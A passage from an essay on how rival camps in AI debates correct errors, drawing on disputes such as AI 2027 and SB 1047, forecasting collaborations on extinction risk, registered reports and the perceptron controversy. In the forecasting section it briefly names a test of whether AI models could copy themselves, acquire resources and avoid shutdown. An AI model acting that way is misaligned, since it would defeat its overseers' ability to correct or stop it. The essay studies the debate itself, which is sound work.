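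The larger problem is that the researchers tested only part of the claim. Their participants rated each danger separately, right after reading a few headlines, and could rate everything as serious. A legislator has a limited number of hearings, a newspaper has one front page, and a foundation that funds research on rogue AI can't spend the same money studying biased hiring software. Critics such as the House of Lords were worried about the effect on policymakers. To test for that effect, researchers could count hearings, laws and grants about present harms before and after the May 2023 statement on extinction, and compare them with the same counts for another technology.

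The safety camp was happy to accept the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cited it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which overstates the finding. The piece angrily criticized Hoes for referring to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study on social media, but argued that any bias she had must have run against the safety camp, which made her finding more credible. People can thus find a result more persuasive when it comes from an apparent opponent than from an ally, at least when the result favors their side.

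The claim's proponents have shown no sign of changing their minds. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna repeated the argument in their book *The AI Con*, which came out a month after the study but must have gone to press before it. They could reasonably answer that the study wasn't about the institutions they criticize. That answer would have been harder to give if Hoes and Gilardi had first agreed with them on what result would count against the claim.

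### Why some corrections went further than others

In every case but the last, the main critic had a stake in the argument and came from outside the camp that had spread the claim. Masley and titotal each found errors that a friendly audience had missed or passed over for months. This supports the view that opponents provide scrutiny that allies don't. Hao and Lifland also helped by answering their critics personally, which people who see each other as liars seldom do.

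Masley and titotal were rude about the work but did not dismiss its authors as corrupt or dishonest. The errors they found, a wrong unit and a faulty formula, were also the easiest to prove. Because the least hostile disputes here were among the easiest to settle, we can't tell from these cases whether the milder hostility or the ease of proof mattered more. The exception is the claim about SB 1047, which its promoters stood by even though it was easy to check, but both financial interest and ill will gave them reason to keep it.

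Even a complete correction at the source only partly reached the audience. Hao could change her book but not what readers of the first edition remembered, and the AI Futures Project had to correct newspapers' accounts of its own correction. Getting corrections to the audience, the last part of the fourth step, may need as much attention as the quarrels between experts.

| Claim and camp | Main critic | Tone | Time until something changed | What changed | Did those who repeated it change? |
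|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center could use 1,000 times a town's water (ethics) | Masley, effective altruist | Scathing, then warm | One month | Ratio cut from 1,045 to 1.045 | *Wired* reported it; otherwise unclear |
| AI 2027 timeline model (safety) | titotal, physicist and blogger | Harsh but cooperative | Days for first concessions, six months for a new model | Graph, arguments and code; the 2026 forecast rests on new evidence | Newspapers reported the revision inaccurately |
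| Reasoning models hit a fundamental limit (skeptics) | Lawsen, safety funder; later a Spanish team | Joking, then technical | Days for a rebuttal, a month for a replication | Other researchers read the result more narrowly; Apple's team kept its conclusion | Marcus rejected the objections |
| SB 1047 would jail developers for mistakes (accelerationists) | Wiener, the bill's author | Accusatory on both sides | Two months | The bill lost its perjury clause; the claim stood | No sign of it |
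| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms (ethics) | Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists | Neutral paper, mocking post | Nearly two years until a test | Evidence against distraction among the public; policymakers untested | No sign of it |

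## What happens when opponents work together on a test

In most of the five disputes, one side published a claim, the other attacked it, and people discussed what evidence would settle the matter only after that. An adversarial collaboration starts with that discussion. People who disagree design a study together to test their competing predictions, and they agree before seeing the results on what would count against each side. They have to read each other's work and keep talking, which rules out both open hostility and disengagement. If hostility is the main reason the AI camps don't correct each other, these collaborations should bring the participants' views closer together.

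### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The closest thing to a test of this idea in AI began on 1 April 2023, days after the pause letter. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

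Eleven participants were "skeptics" who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events over the next year or two. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them. The organizers looked for people on both sides who would collaborate well.

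The participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they summarized each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls and stepped in a few times when a discussion turned combative. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky on the importance of AI and questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

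The two sides did learn each other's arguments. At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments for each position, and the lists from a position's opponents largely matched those from its supporters. For example, both groups named the difficulty of killing every last person as a main reason to think the risk was low. Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves and didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants complained of being misunderstood, but 13 of the 22 said they were satisfied with the other group and four said they were dissatisfied.

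Understanding the arguments hardly changed the forecasts. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. But the skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so whether they moved toward the other side depends on which average one uses. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that might have come from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

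### Disagreement without hostility

At the end of the study, participants who were polite, paid to listen and able to explain the opposing case still gave estimates of extinction risk that differed by a factor of more than 150. This is good evidence that disagreement about extinction can persist without hostility.

The study is weaker evidence about what friendly contact can achieve. It had no comparison group, such as similar people who followed the news for eight weeks without talking to opponents, so we can't tell whether the discussion caused any of the five-point drop or prevented a larger one. The sample of 22 people was also small, and the organizers chose them because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most.

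The superforecasters also had no prior feud with the safety researchers, and the study did not set out to include accelerationists or the ethics camp. It therefore can't show what would happen if two camps that despised each other reconciled.

Rosenberg and colleagues did find a less open form of distrust. When they asked what news by 2030 would change people's forecasts, each group responded most to a change of mind among people like themselves. If at least three of five named researchers who work on controlling AI's goals halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. If the typical superforecaster came to put the risk at 5% or more, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

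O'Connor and Weatherall's simulated agents also discount those who disagree with them, even though the simulation doesn't include hostility. The participants may have had good reasons for doing the same. One skeptic said that since these researchers' arguments didn't persuade him now, he wasn't sure why he should follow them if they changed their minds. But if everyone reasons this way, a camp can correct its own members much more easily than it can correct its opponents, even when the two camps get along well.

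### What a crux can and cannot do

The study's main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all due to be answered by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if the answer were "yes".

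Suppose someone puts that risk at 25% and has found a crux with a 20% chance of coming true. If it comes true, her forecast will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her forecast will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average out to where she started:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

If a typical member of the concerned group is consistent, she should expect the answer to a crux to leave her forecast unchanged on average. If she expected it to lower her forecast, she should already have lowered it. Rosenberg and colleagues use her forecasts for each possible answer to show how informative the best crux was. Its answer would give her only about 5% of the information she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

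A question that matters to one person may mean nothing to her opponent, so they also looked for questions that would bring pairs of opponents closer. The best one asked whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, whom the researchers call Yael and Blake, the forecasts were:

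| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptic) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would widen the gap between them to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, while a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. Yael gave "yes" a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, which the researchers combined into 22.17%. The expected gap is then 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which makes the reduction 5.35%, or about 1.2 points.

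Even this small gain depends on whose forecast is right. If the chance of a "yes" is 31.5%, as Yael estimates, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because her own estimates imply that her forecast won't change on average. The expected gap shrinks only to the extent that the alarming discovery is less likely than she thinks, as Blake believes. The best crux in the study would therefore narrow the gap mainly by reassuring worried people if nothing happened, rather than by persuading skeptics.

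In principle, resolving a crux could remove far more of a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk at 1% and 40%. Both say it would be 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so learning whether it happens would remove almost all of their disagreement.

The real participants disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and about what such growth would mean. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would be a sign that AI was becoming dangerous. Both groups were divided on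 this question.

The search showed that the two groups agreed more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Most of the dispute was about timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. Knowing this helps people who want to correct each other's errors, though no test could settle the dispute about timing by 2030.

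Participants may also have been poor judges of what would change their minds. One question described two AI disasters within three years, the second much worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would put the risk of extinction or permanent collapse at 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but some lowered their forecasts that spring because of policy news. A real event could therefore change people's forecasts by more or by less than they predicted.

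### How the forecasts have fared since 2023

The skeptics came from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 tournament questions settled by mid-2025. But participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's figures, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later occurred, while experts gave 24.6%. The typical superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the typical expert expected it in 2030. AI models reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

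These results describe the tournament as a whole, not the eleven skeptics, and the experts in it were not the concerned group from the later study. Underestimating the speed of progress weakens the skeptics' argument that dangerous AI is centuries away, but it gives little evidence about whether such an AI would want to kill everyone or could do so.

Some of the 2023 cruxes have been answered early, or nearly answered. One was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, and mathematicians have had a proof of it, made with AI, since November 2026. The skeptics had put the chance of a "yes" at 20% and the concerned group at 10%, so the group that expected slower progress overall forecast this question better.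 By the participants' own account, though, the answer should hardly matter, because a "yes" left the median skeptic's estimate at 0.12% and the median concerned participant's at 20%.

Another question was whether an AI would out-forecast a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The concerned group put the probability at 33% and the skeptics put it at 19%. Earlier in 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* said the very best human forecasters still had a small lead and predicted that AI would catch up in about six months.

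Nobody yet knows whether such events have changed the minds of the 22 participants, which eight weeks of discussion failed to do. After three and a half years of further evidence, asking them again would be an easy way to find out.

In 2023, nearly all the participants, skeptics included, were prepared to treat an alarming finding by METR as a sign of danger. Since September 2026, critics have called METR a tool of the doomers, and many people who doubt AI's dangers might now dismiss the same finding. A crux works only if both sides trust whoever announces the answer. Hostility could therefore remove one of the few things that might narrow the gap between Yael and Blake, even if it didn't create that gap.

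### How scholars in other fields remember their collaborations

One disappointing study could be due to bad luck or an unusually hard topic. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) took a wider view in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacting 87 people from 18 projects, mostly in psychology and economics. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied, including three who had served as neutral arbiters.

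About 34% of the 29 respondents said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those who said it was complicated often described a result in which each theory held under different conditions. Nobody said the evidence had favored the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. An arbiter who had worked on several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't justified a complete change, since they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

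Most of these scholars remembered little conflict, and the most common answer was that there had been none. Of the 29, 27 would work with opponents again, though nine of those had reservations. One found the usual exchange of article, comment and reply "much more confrontational, much less constructive". The arbiters paused heated meetings, and some negotiated with the two sides in separate email threads, which may have helped limit conflict.

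But nobody who had abandoned a collaboration answered the survey. The results therefore probably omit projects that ended in bitter arguments, as well as scholars who refused to work with an opponent. Isch and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also found that participants' main advice was to choose an adversary carefully, which suggests that these projects require goodwill at least as much as they produce it. Tetlock and Clark have long promoted adversarial collaboration, and Tetlock also co-authored the AI forecasting study, so much of the evidence on the method comes from its supporters, though they did publish a study in which it changed very little.

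Opponents sometimes converge. In June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported on a dispute about how people judge the share of minority faces in a group of pictures, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. One question was whether people overestimate that share even more when the minority is also a minority where they live. Language models sorted out the competing claims and suggested first drafts of the experiments, which the researchers then refined and registered in advance. People did overestimate more in that case, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The researchers had no comparison with an ordinary collaboration, so the study can't show how much the AI helped.

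The faces dispute was easier to resolve than the one about extinction because an experiment could answer it, and both sides could see the data during the project. The forecasters had eight weeks to consider a question about 2100, with almost no new evidence except the news.

### A joint test amid a public fight

Consciousness research is a harder case, because the opponents had plenty of data and still fought. Two of the best-known theories differ on where in the brain conscious experience arises. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and places it mainly at the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory, whose leading proponent is Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal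 cortex is central to this process.

In a project called Cogitate, supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments. They showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and recorded their brain activity with scanners or, in some epilepsy patients, with implanted electrodes. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2025.

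| | Integrated information | Global workspace | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about the picture? | The back of the cortex, with nothing gained by adding the front | The prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas did, but the front carried little about some features, such as which way an object faced |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is visible | A burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active throughout; the second burst was mostly missing |
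| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The front and the back, briefly | Some synchrony between front and back, but none that lasted within the back |

Each theory made some correct predictions and some wrong ones that its supporters had accepted as fair tests. The worst result for integrated information theory was the missing synchrony, since the theory says that connections within the back of the cortex determine what a person experiences. The worst result for global workspace theory was the missing second burst. The leading proponents of both theories kept their views, but they now have specific failures to explain, and they can't blame those failures on an experiment designed by their opponents.

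The Cogitate team presented its first results in New York in June 2023, and some press coverage treated integrated information theory as a leading theory that had done well. That September, 124 researchers, including supporters of rival theories, signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They objected that the experiments had tested only some side predictions, not the theory's core, and that the theory implied absurd conclusions, such as that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers, who has his own doubts about the theory, thought the label was wildly disproportionate and damaged the whole field.

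The objection about side predictions deserves an answer whatever one thinks of the label. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a different consciousness project called INTREPID, explains how the problem arises. A joint experiment needs a prediction from every theory. When theories try to explain different things, some can make a prediction only by adding extra assumptions, and the compromise may test something peripheral to the theories. This is a drawback of getting opponents to agree on a test. Supporters of a theory can also dismiss a bad result by saying the prediction was peripheral, so it helps if they state beforehand how much a failure would count against the theory.

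Calling the theory "pseudoscience" placed it outside science altogether, which comes close to treating its supporters as unworthy of reply. The two sides kept replying to each other anyway. In March 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* published a version of the critics' case along with a response from the theory's defenders, and the Cogitate results came out the following month. The hostility didn't stop the data from appearing or keep either theory's failures from becoming public.

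The collaboration also didn't prevent the hostility. Only a small part of the field had agreed on the rules, and favorable publicity for one side was enough to provoke researchers who had never accepted the test. The same could easily happen in AI if a few safety researchers and a few skeptics ran a joint study, because thousands of people would hear about it without having had a say in its design.

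### What the authors of "AI 2027" and their critics agreed on

Public opponents in the AI debate have worked together on one prominent project, an essay rather than a test. In April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new tools. Readers soon treated the two works as opposite poles of the debate.

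That November, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the *AI 2027* authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that it would soon get close to the top score on most existing benchmarks but might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that nobody had solved how to align AI with human goals, and that AI systems shouldn't make important decisions or control critical infrastructure. Both teams wanted more transparency and auditing, and wanted governments to understand the industry well enough to notice if a company secretly used AI to improve AI very rapidly.

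The agreement was substantive. A reader who knew the two camps only from social media might not have guessed that the skeptics considered alignment unsolved, or that the forecasters thought spreading AI through the economy was generally good. Several of the shared recommendations don't depend on who is right about the future, so governments could act on them while the argument continues.

The two teams did not resolve their main dispute. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly a system that could do everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came soon. But they disagreed about how likely it was to come soon. The *AI 2027* team expected AI to transform the world within about a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected nothing so abrupt. The disagreement widened a year later, when the *AI 2027* team made a new prediction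 that AI would probably match the best AI researchers in 2027.

Still, these five authors are better placed than most participants in the 2023 study, who couldn't agree on what explosive growth would imply about AI. The five largely agree on what strong AGI would mean and differ over whether it is coming soon. They resemble the imaginary pair who would agree once they knew about growth, except that economists can measure growth and nobody has an accepted test for strong AGI. They could get closer to that pair's position by choosing a few measurements for the end of 2027, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research, and an evaluator whose findings both teams would accept.

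## What restored productive disagreement in psychology and neural network research

An adversarial collaboration needs opponents who are willing to work together, and in a large field most people never do. Psychology and neural network research both came through bitter disputes without a general reconciliation. Psychologists changed the rules for publishing research after a fight over experiments that other teams couldn't repeat. A neural network won a 2012 contest by such a wide margin that many people who had dismissed the approach took it up.

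### Failed replications and "methodological terrorism"

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense the future. Few psychologists believed him, but he had used the field's ordinary methods, so they wondered what other false findings those methods had produced. The next year a Belgian team repeated a famous experiment by John Bargh, in which students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. The team timed the students with infrared sensors and found the effect only when the experimenters expected it. In a blog post, Bargh called the team "incompetent or ill-informed". In 2015 a large group of researchers reported that they had repeated 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

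Journals had done little to expose the problem. *Registered Reports*, the editorial for a 2014 journal issue of replications, notes that editors and reviewers often advised against publishing such work. Much of the criticism therefore appeared on blogs and social media, where nobody moderated it.

In September 2016, a draft column by Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science (APS), leaked online. In the passages that Discover quoted, Fiske complained that "self-appointed data police" were attacking people's research and careers, and accused some critics of "methodological terrorism". She wrote that these attacks were driving students out of the field and professors into early retirement, but gave no names or numbers. She wanted critics to use moderated channels such as peer review.

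The draft caused an uproar, and APS explained in *Draft of Observer Column Sparks Strong Social Media Response* that its editors were still working on the piece. The philosopher Deborah Mayo called the comparison with terrorism "reprehensible" in *A new front in the statistics wars?* (2016). Yarkoni (2016) rejected the diagnosis altogether in *There is no “tone” problem in psychology*. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *what has happened down here is the winds have changed* (2016) that someone who finds a bug in code you approved is your collaborator, not your adversary. Fiske's published column was milder, and the APS president added a note that the column was not an attack on open science.

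Calling critics terrorists is hostile by the definition used here, because it implies that they don't deserve a reply. Gelman could be personal too. In an extract in Boing Boing's *Psychology's reproducibility crisis* (2016), he wrote that Bargh and another psychologist, Roy Baumeister, "just can't handle it" when replications fail. But he also said he had no idea how much of Fiske's own work would replicate, because he had never checked.

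Fiske's worry that abuse drives people away was reasonable, as the study of Wikipedia editors suggests. Her remedy, that critics go back to peer review and journals, was weaker. Peer reviewers had approved the doubtful studies and journals had often refused to print the corrections, so critics had little reason to go back unless those channels changed.

### How a registered report works

By then some journals had changed. In 2013 the journal *Cortex* began to offer registered reports, which journals review before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals have since adopted the format. It has four steps:

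1. Researchers send the journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data.
2. Reviewers, who may include people who doubt the hypothesis, suggest changes. The journal then rejects the plan or promises to publish the study whatever it finds.
3. The researchers run the study as planned.
4. Reviewers check that the researchers kept to the plan and that their conclusions follow from the data. The researchers may add other analyses if they label them as unplanned.

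The promise in the second step matters most. Ordinarily, a positive result improves an author's chance of publication, so the author has a reason to try several analyses and report the one that worked. The promise removes that reason. It also prevents reviewers from deciding that the methods were poor after seeing a result they dislike, as Mahoney's reviewers did in 1977.

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The data supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

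A little arithmetic shows why 96% is suspicious. Suppose that half of the hypotheses psychologists test are true, that a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, and that it has a 5% chance of "detecting" one that doesn't exist. The expected share of positive results is then:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%

This is close to the figure for registered reports. Even if every hypothesis were true, such studies would get positive results only 80% of the time. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to be right almost every time and run much larger studies than they usually do.

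The comparison doesn't prove that the format caused the whole difference. Researchers may choose the format for ideas they doubt, and more than half of the registered reports were replications. But among the others, only half of the hypotheses were supported, still far below 96%. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, noted that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format reduces bias as intended.

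### The rules changed before the manners

Psychologists adopted registered reports while they were still hostile to one another. One of the replications in the 2014 issue failed to support Simone Schnall's finding that people judged wrongdoing less harshly after thinking about cleanliness. Schnall had seen the plan beforehand, but when the results arrived, she objected that too many participants had chosen the harshest ratings for any difference to show. One of the replicators had joked on his blog about an "epic fail", for which he later apologized, and the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert called the replicators "shameless little bullies". Fiske's draft leaked two years later.

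The new format improved what people argued about. Nobody could plausibly say that the replicators had hidden an inconvenient result, because the journal had agreed to publish any result. Schnall's objection was about the spread of the ratings, and several outsiders tested it using the public data. It is hard to say whether psychologists have become more civil since then, because no one seems to have measured it. But the order of events shows that a field can adopt better rules during a fight.

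The rules had much less effect on claims already in print. Paul von Hippel, a researcher at the University of Texas, followed citations to 98 of the papers that the 2015 project had tried to replicate. He estimated that a failed replication reduced later citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Fewer than 3% of the papers that cited an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it. Tom Hardwicke and colleagues examined four famous findings that large multi-laboratory studies had strongly contradicted. Favorable citations declined slightly, but most papers that cited the original finding didn't mention the contrary evidence.

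Many of these authors probably never heard about the replications, so ignorance may explain the pattern better than ill will. Either way, registered reports make new errors less likely but don't remove old ones. If the AI field adopted registered reports, it would still need a way to tell people that a claim they had repeated was wrong.

### Rosenblatt's machine and its critics

The neural network dispute began with an overstated claim. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy's research office announced the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognize patterns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. An Oklahoma newspaper called it a "Frankenstein Monster". For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed people from both sides and found each blamed the other for the bad feeling. Rosenblatt complained that the press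 had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". His rivals, who wanted to build intelligence from explicit rules and symbols, thought he had encouraged the coverage. The Navy official who funded him said the office needed publicity to keep its public support.

Marvin Minsky of MIT, the leading critic, had gone to the same high school as Rosenblatt. Their public quarrels at conferences drew spectators. At first Minsky didn't believe Rosenblatt's central mathematical claim, that if any setting of the connections could do a task, the training procedure would find one. The claim turned out to be correct, and Minsky then began to ask which tasks no setting could do.

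He and Seymour Papert spent years on this question and published their answer in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. A tiny example shows the kind of limit they proved. Take a single unit with two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold t. We want it to say "yes" when exactly one input is on. That requires:

- w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so that either input alone gives "yes"
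- 0 ≤ t, so that no input gives "no"
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so that both together give "no"

The first line implies that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, which contradicts the last line. No choice of weights works, so training the unit for longer can't help.

A second layer solves the problem. A hidden unit h switches on only when both inputs, a and b, are on, and the final unit outputs "yes" when a + b − 2h is above 0.5. This total is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. But in 1969 nobody in the field had a good way to train networks with several layers, and Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that such networks would prove no better.

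Papert later admitted in *One AI or Many?* that there had been "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*, and that he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting research money. Their proofs were still correct, and Rosenblatt's admirers hadn't found them. This is the best evidence from either field that opponents check claims more thoroughly than friends do.

People later wrongly applied a proof about single-layer machines to all neural networks. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure, and that the potential of multilayer machines was mostly unexplored. He was right, but few people were left to pursue the idea. Two other leading groups had already given up on neural networks, the Pentagon's research agency had chosen to fund symbolic AI, and a 1969 law limited military research money to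 projects with a military use. Rosenblatt had lost most of his grants by the time he died in a boating accident in 1971.

The book was therefore not the only cause of the decline, though people often say it was. In a later article, Olazaran argued that the standard account, in which Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks couldn't work, helped justify the dominance of symbolic AI. The participants' memories changed too. In 1981 Minsky boasted that the book had stopped research on perceptrons. By 1988, when neural networks were fashionable again, Papert was saying that more than half of the book contained findings in their favor and that other people had misused it.

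### A revival that didn't settle the argument

The revival began in the mid-1980s with backpropagation, a method that works out how much each connection in a multilayer network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. This answered the main technical objection but didn't persuade everyone. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks could at best be a way of running symbolic programs, and that the arguments against them had been decisive for decades. The vision researcher Tomaso Poggio joked that brain science caught a new virus of uncritical enthusiasm every 20 years.

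Much of the new support for neural networks came from outside AI. Olazaran cites a 1990 survey of neural network researchers in which 34% came from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and only 18% from computer science. Most had joined in the late 1980s. The field grew largely by attracting people who had taken no part in the earlier quarrel.

Networks with many layers remained hard to train, and other methods overtook them in the 1990s and 2000s. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators in about 2012 because it used a neural network. The reviewers thought it therefore taught nothing about how to design a vision system. They were judging what counts as a good explanation, and better accuracy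 alone couldn't refute that judgment.

### Why a contest persuaded people

Government funders had already found a way around arguments of this kind. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe early AI as rival tribes that couldn't agree on what intelligence was or how to judge theories of it. In the mid-1980s, after many expensive disappointments, the Pentagon's research agency began to judge speech recognition by a contest. Every team had to transcribe recordings it hadn't heard before and reveal its methods, and the most accurate team would get the money.

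The first contest, in 1987, matched a system built on hand-written rules against a statistical one that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly that year and clearly the next, when five more teams took part. Koch and Peterson conclude that a crude measure of accuracy settled a dispute that years of debate had failed to resolve.

The 2012 image-recognition contest followed the same plan. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the four parts of such a benchmark: a task, a shared set of data divided into training and test examples, a scoring method, and a public ranking. Programs in the contest had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labeled examples. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and the organizers kept the test answers secret. The neural network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton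 entered was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

The contest had several advantages over an argument. Its organizers had no entry of their own to promote. The skeptics already used and respected this kind of test. Before he knew the outcome, one of them had told Hinton that only results on realistic photographs would convince the field. The winning margin was too large to attribute to luck.

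Krizhevsky and his co-authors also released their code, so doubters could try the method on their own problems. Unlike O'Connor and Weatherall's simulated doubters, these doubters ran the tests themselves, and within a year or two the method had worked on many other vision problems. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" that only striking results on a familiar benchmark began to overcome.

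### What the neglect cost

Hostility probably delayed modern AI by much less than 40 years. Krizhevsky and his co-authors say that deep networks needed far more labeled data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s. Their own network took five or six days to train on two graphics chips. Judging by peak speeds, a leading supercomputer of 1990 was more than a thousand times slower, so the same training would have taken over 15 years. And no one could have collected a million labeled photographs before people began putting photographs online.

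*The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, makes the same case about computers. Ordinary processors were badly suited to the calculations in neural networks, and suitable chips happened to be developed for video games. But Hooker also points out that researchers had invented versions of backpropagation in 1963 and 1976. Researchers could therefore have used the idea to answer Minsky and Papert years before the revival, but too few people were working on neural networks to see its value. The neglect may have delayed progress on training methods by a decade in the 1970s, and perhaps by a few more years after graphics chips became practical in the late 2000s.

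The decisive result also narrowed the field. Koch and Peterson examined 90,000 papers and found that work on rival methods stagnated after 2013 while work on deep learning grew rapidly. When a paper's success depends on beating the record, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the method that holds it. Koch and Peterson call this a monoculture, and a later version of their work, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes how accuracy displaced other virtues, such as being able to explain how a system works. The contest corrected one premature consensus but helped create another, which might be hard to dislodge if it has a flaw that accuracy scores don't reveal.

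### When the people change instead of their minds

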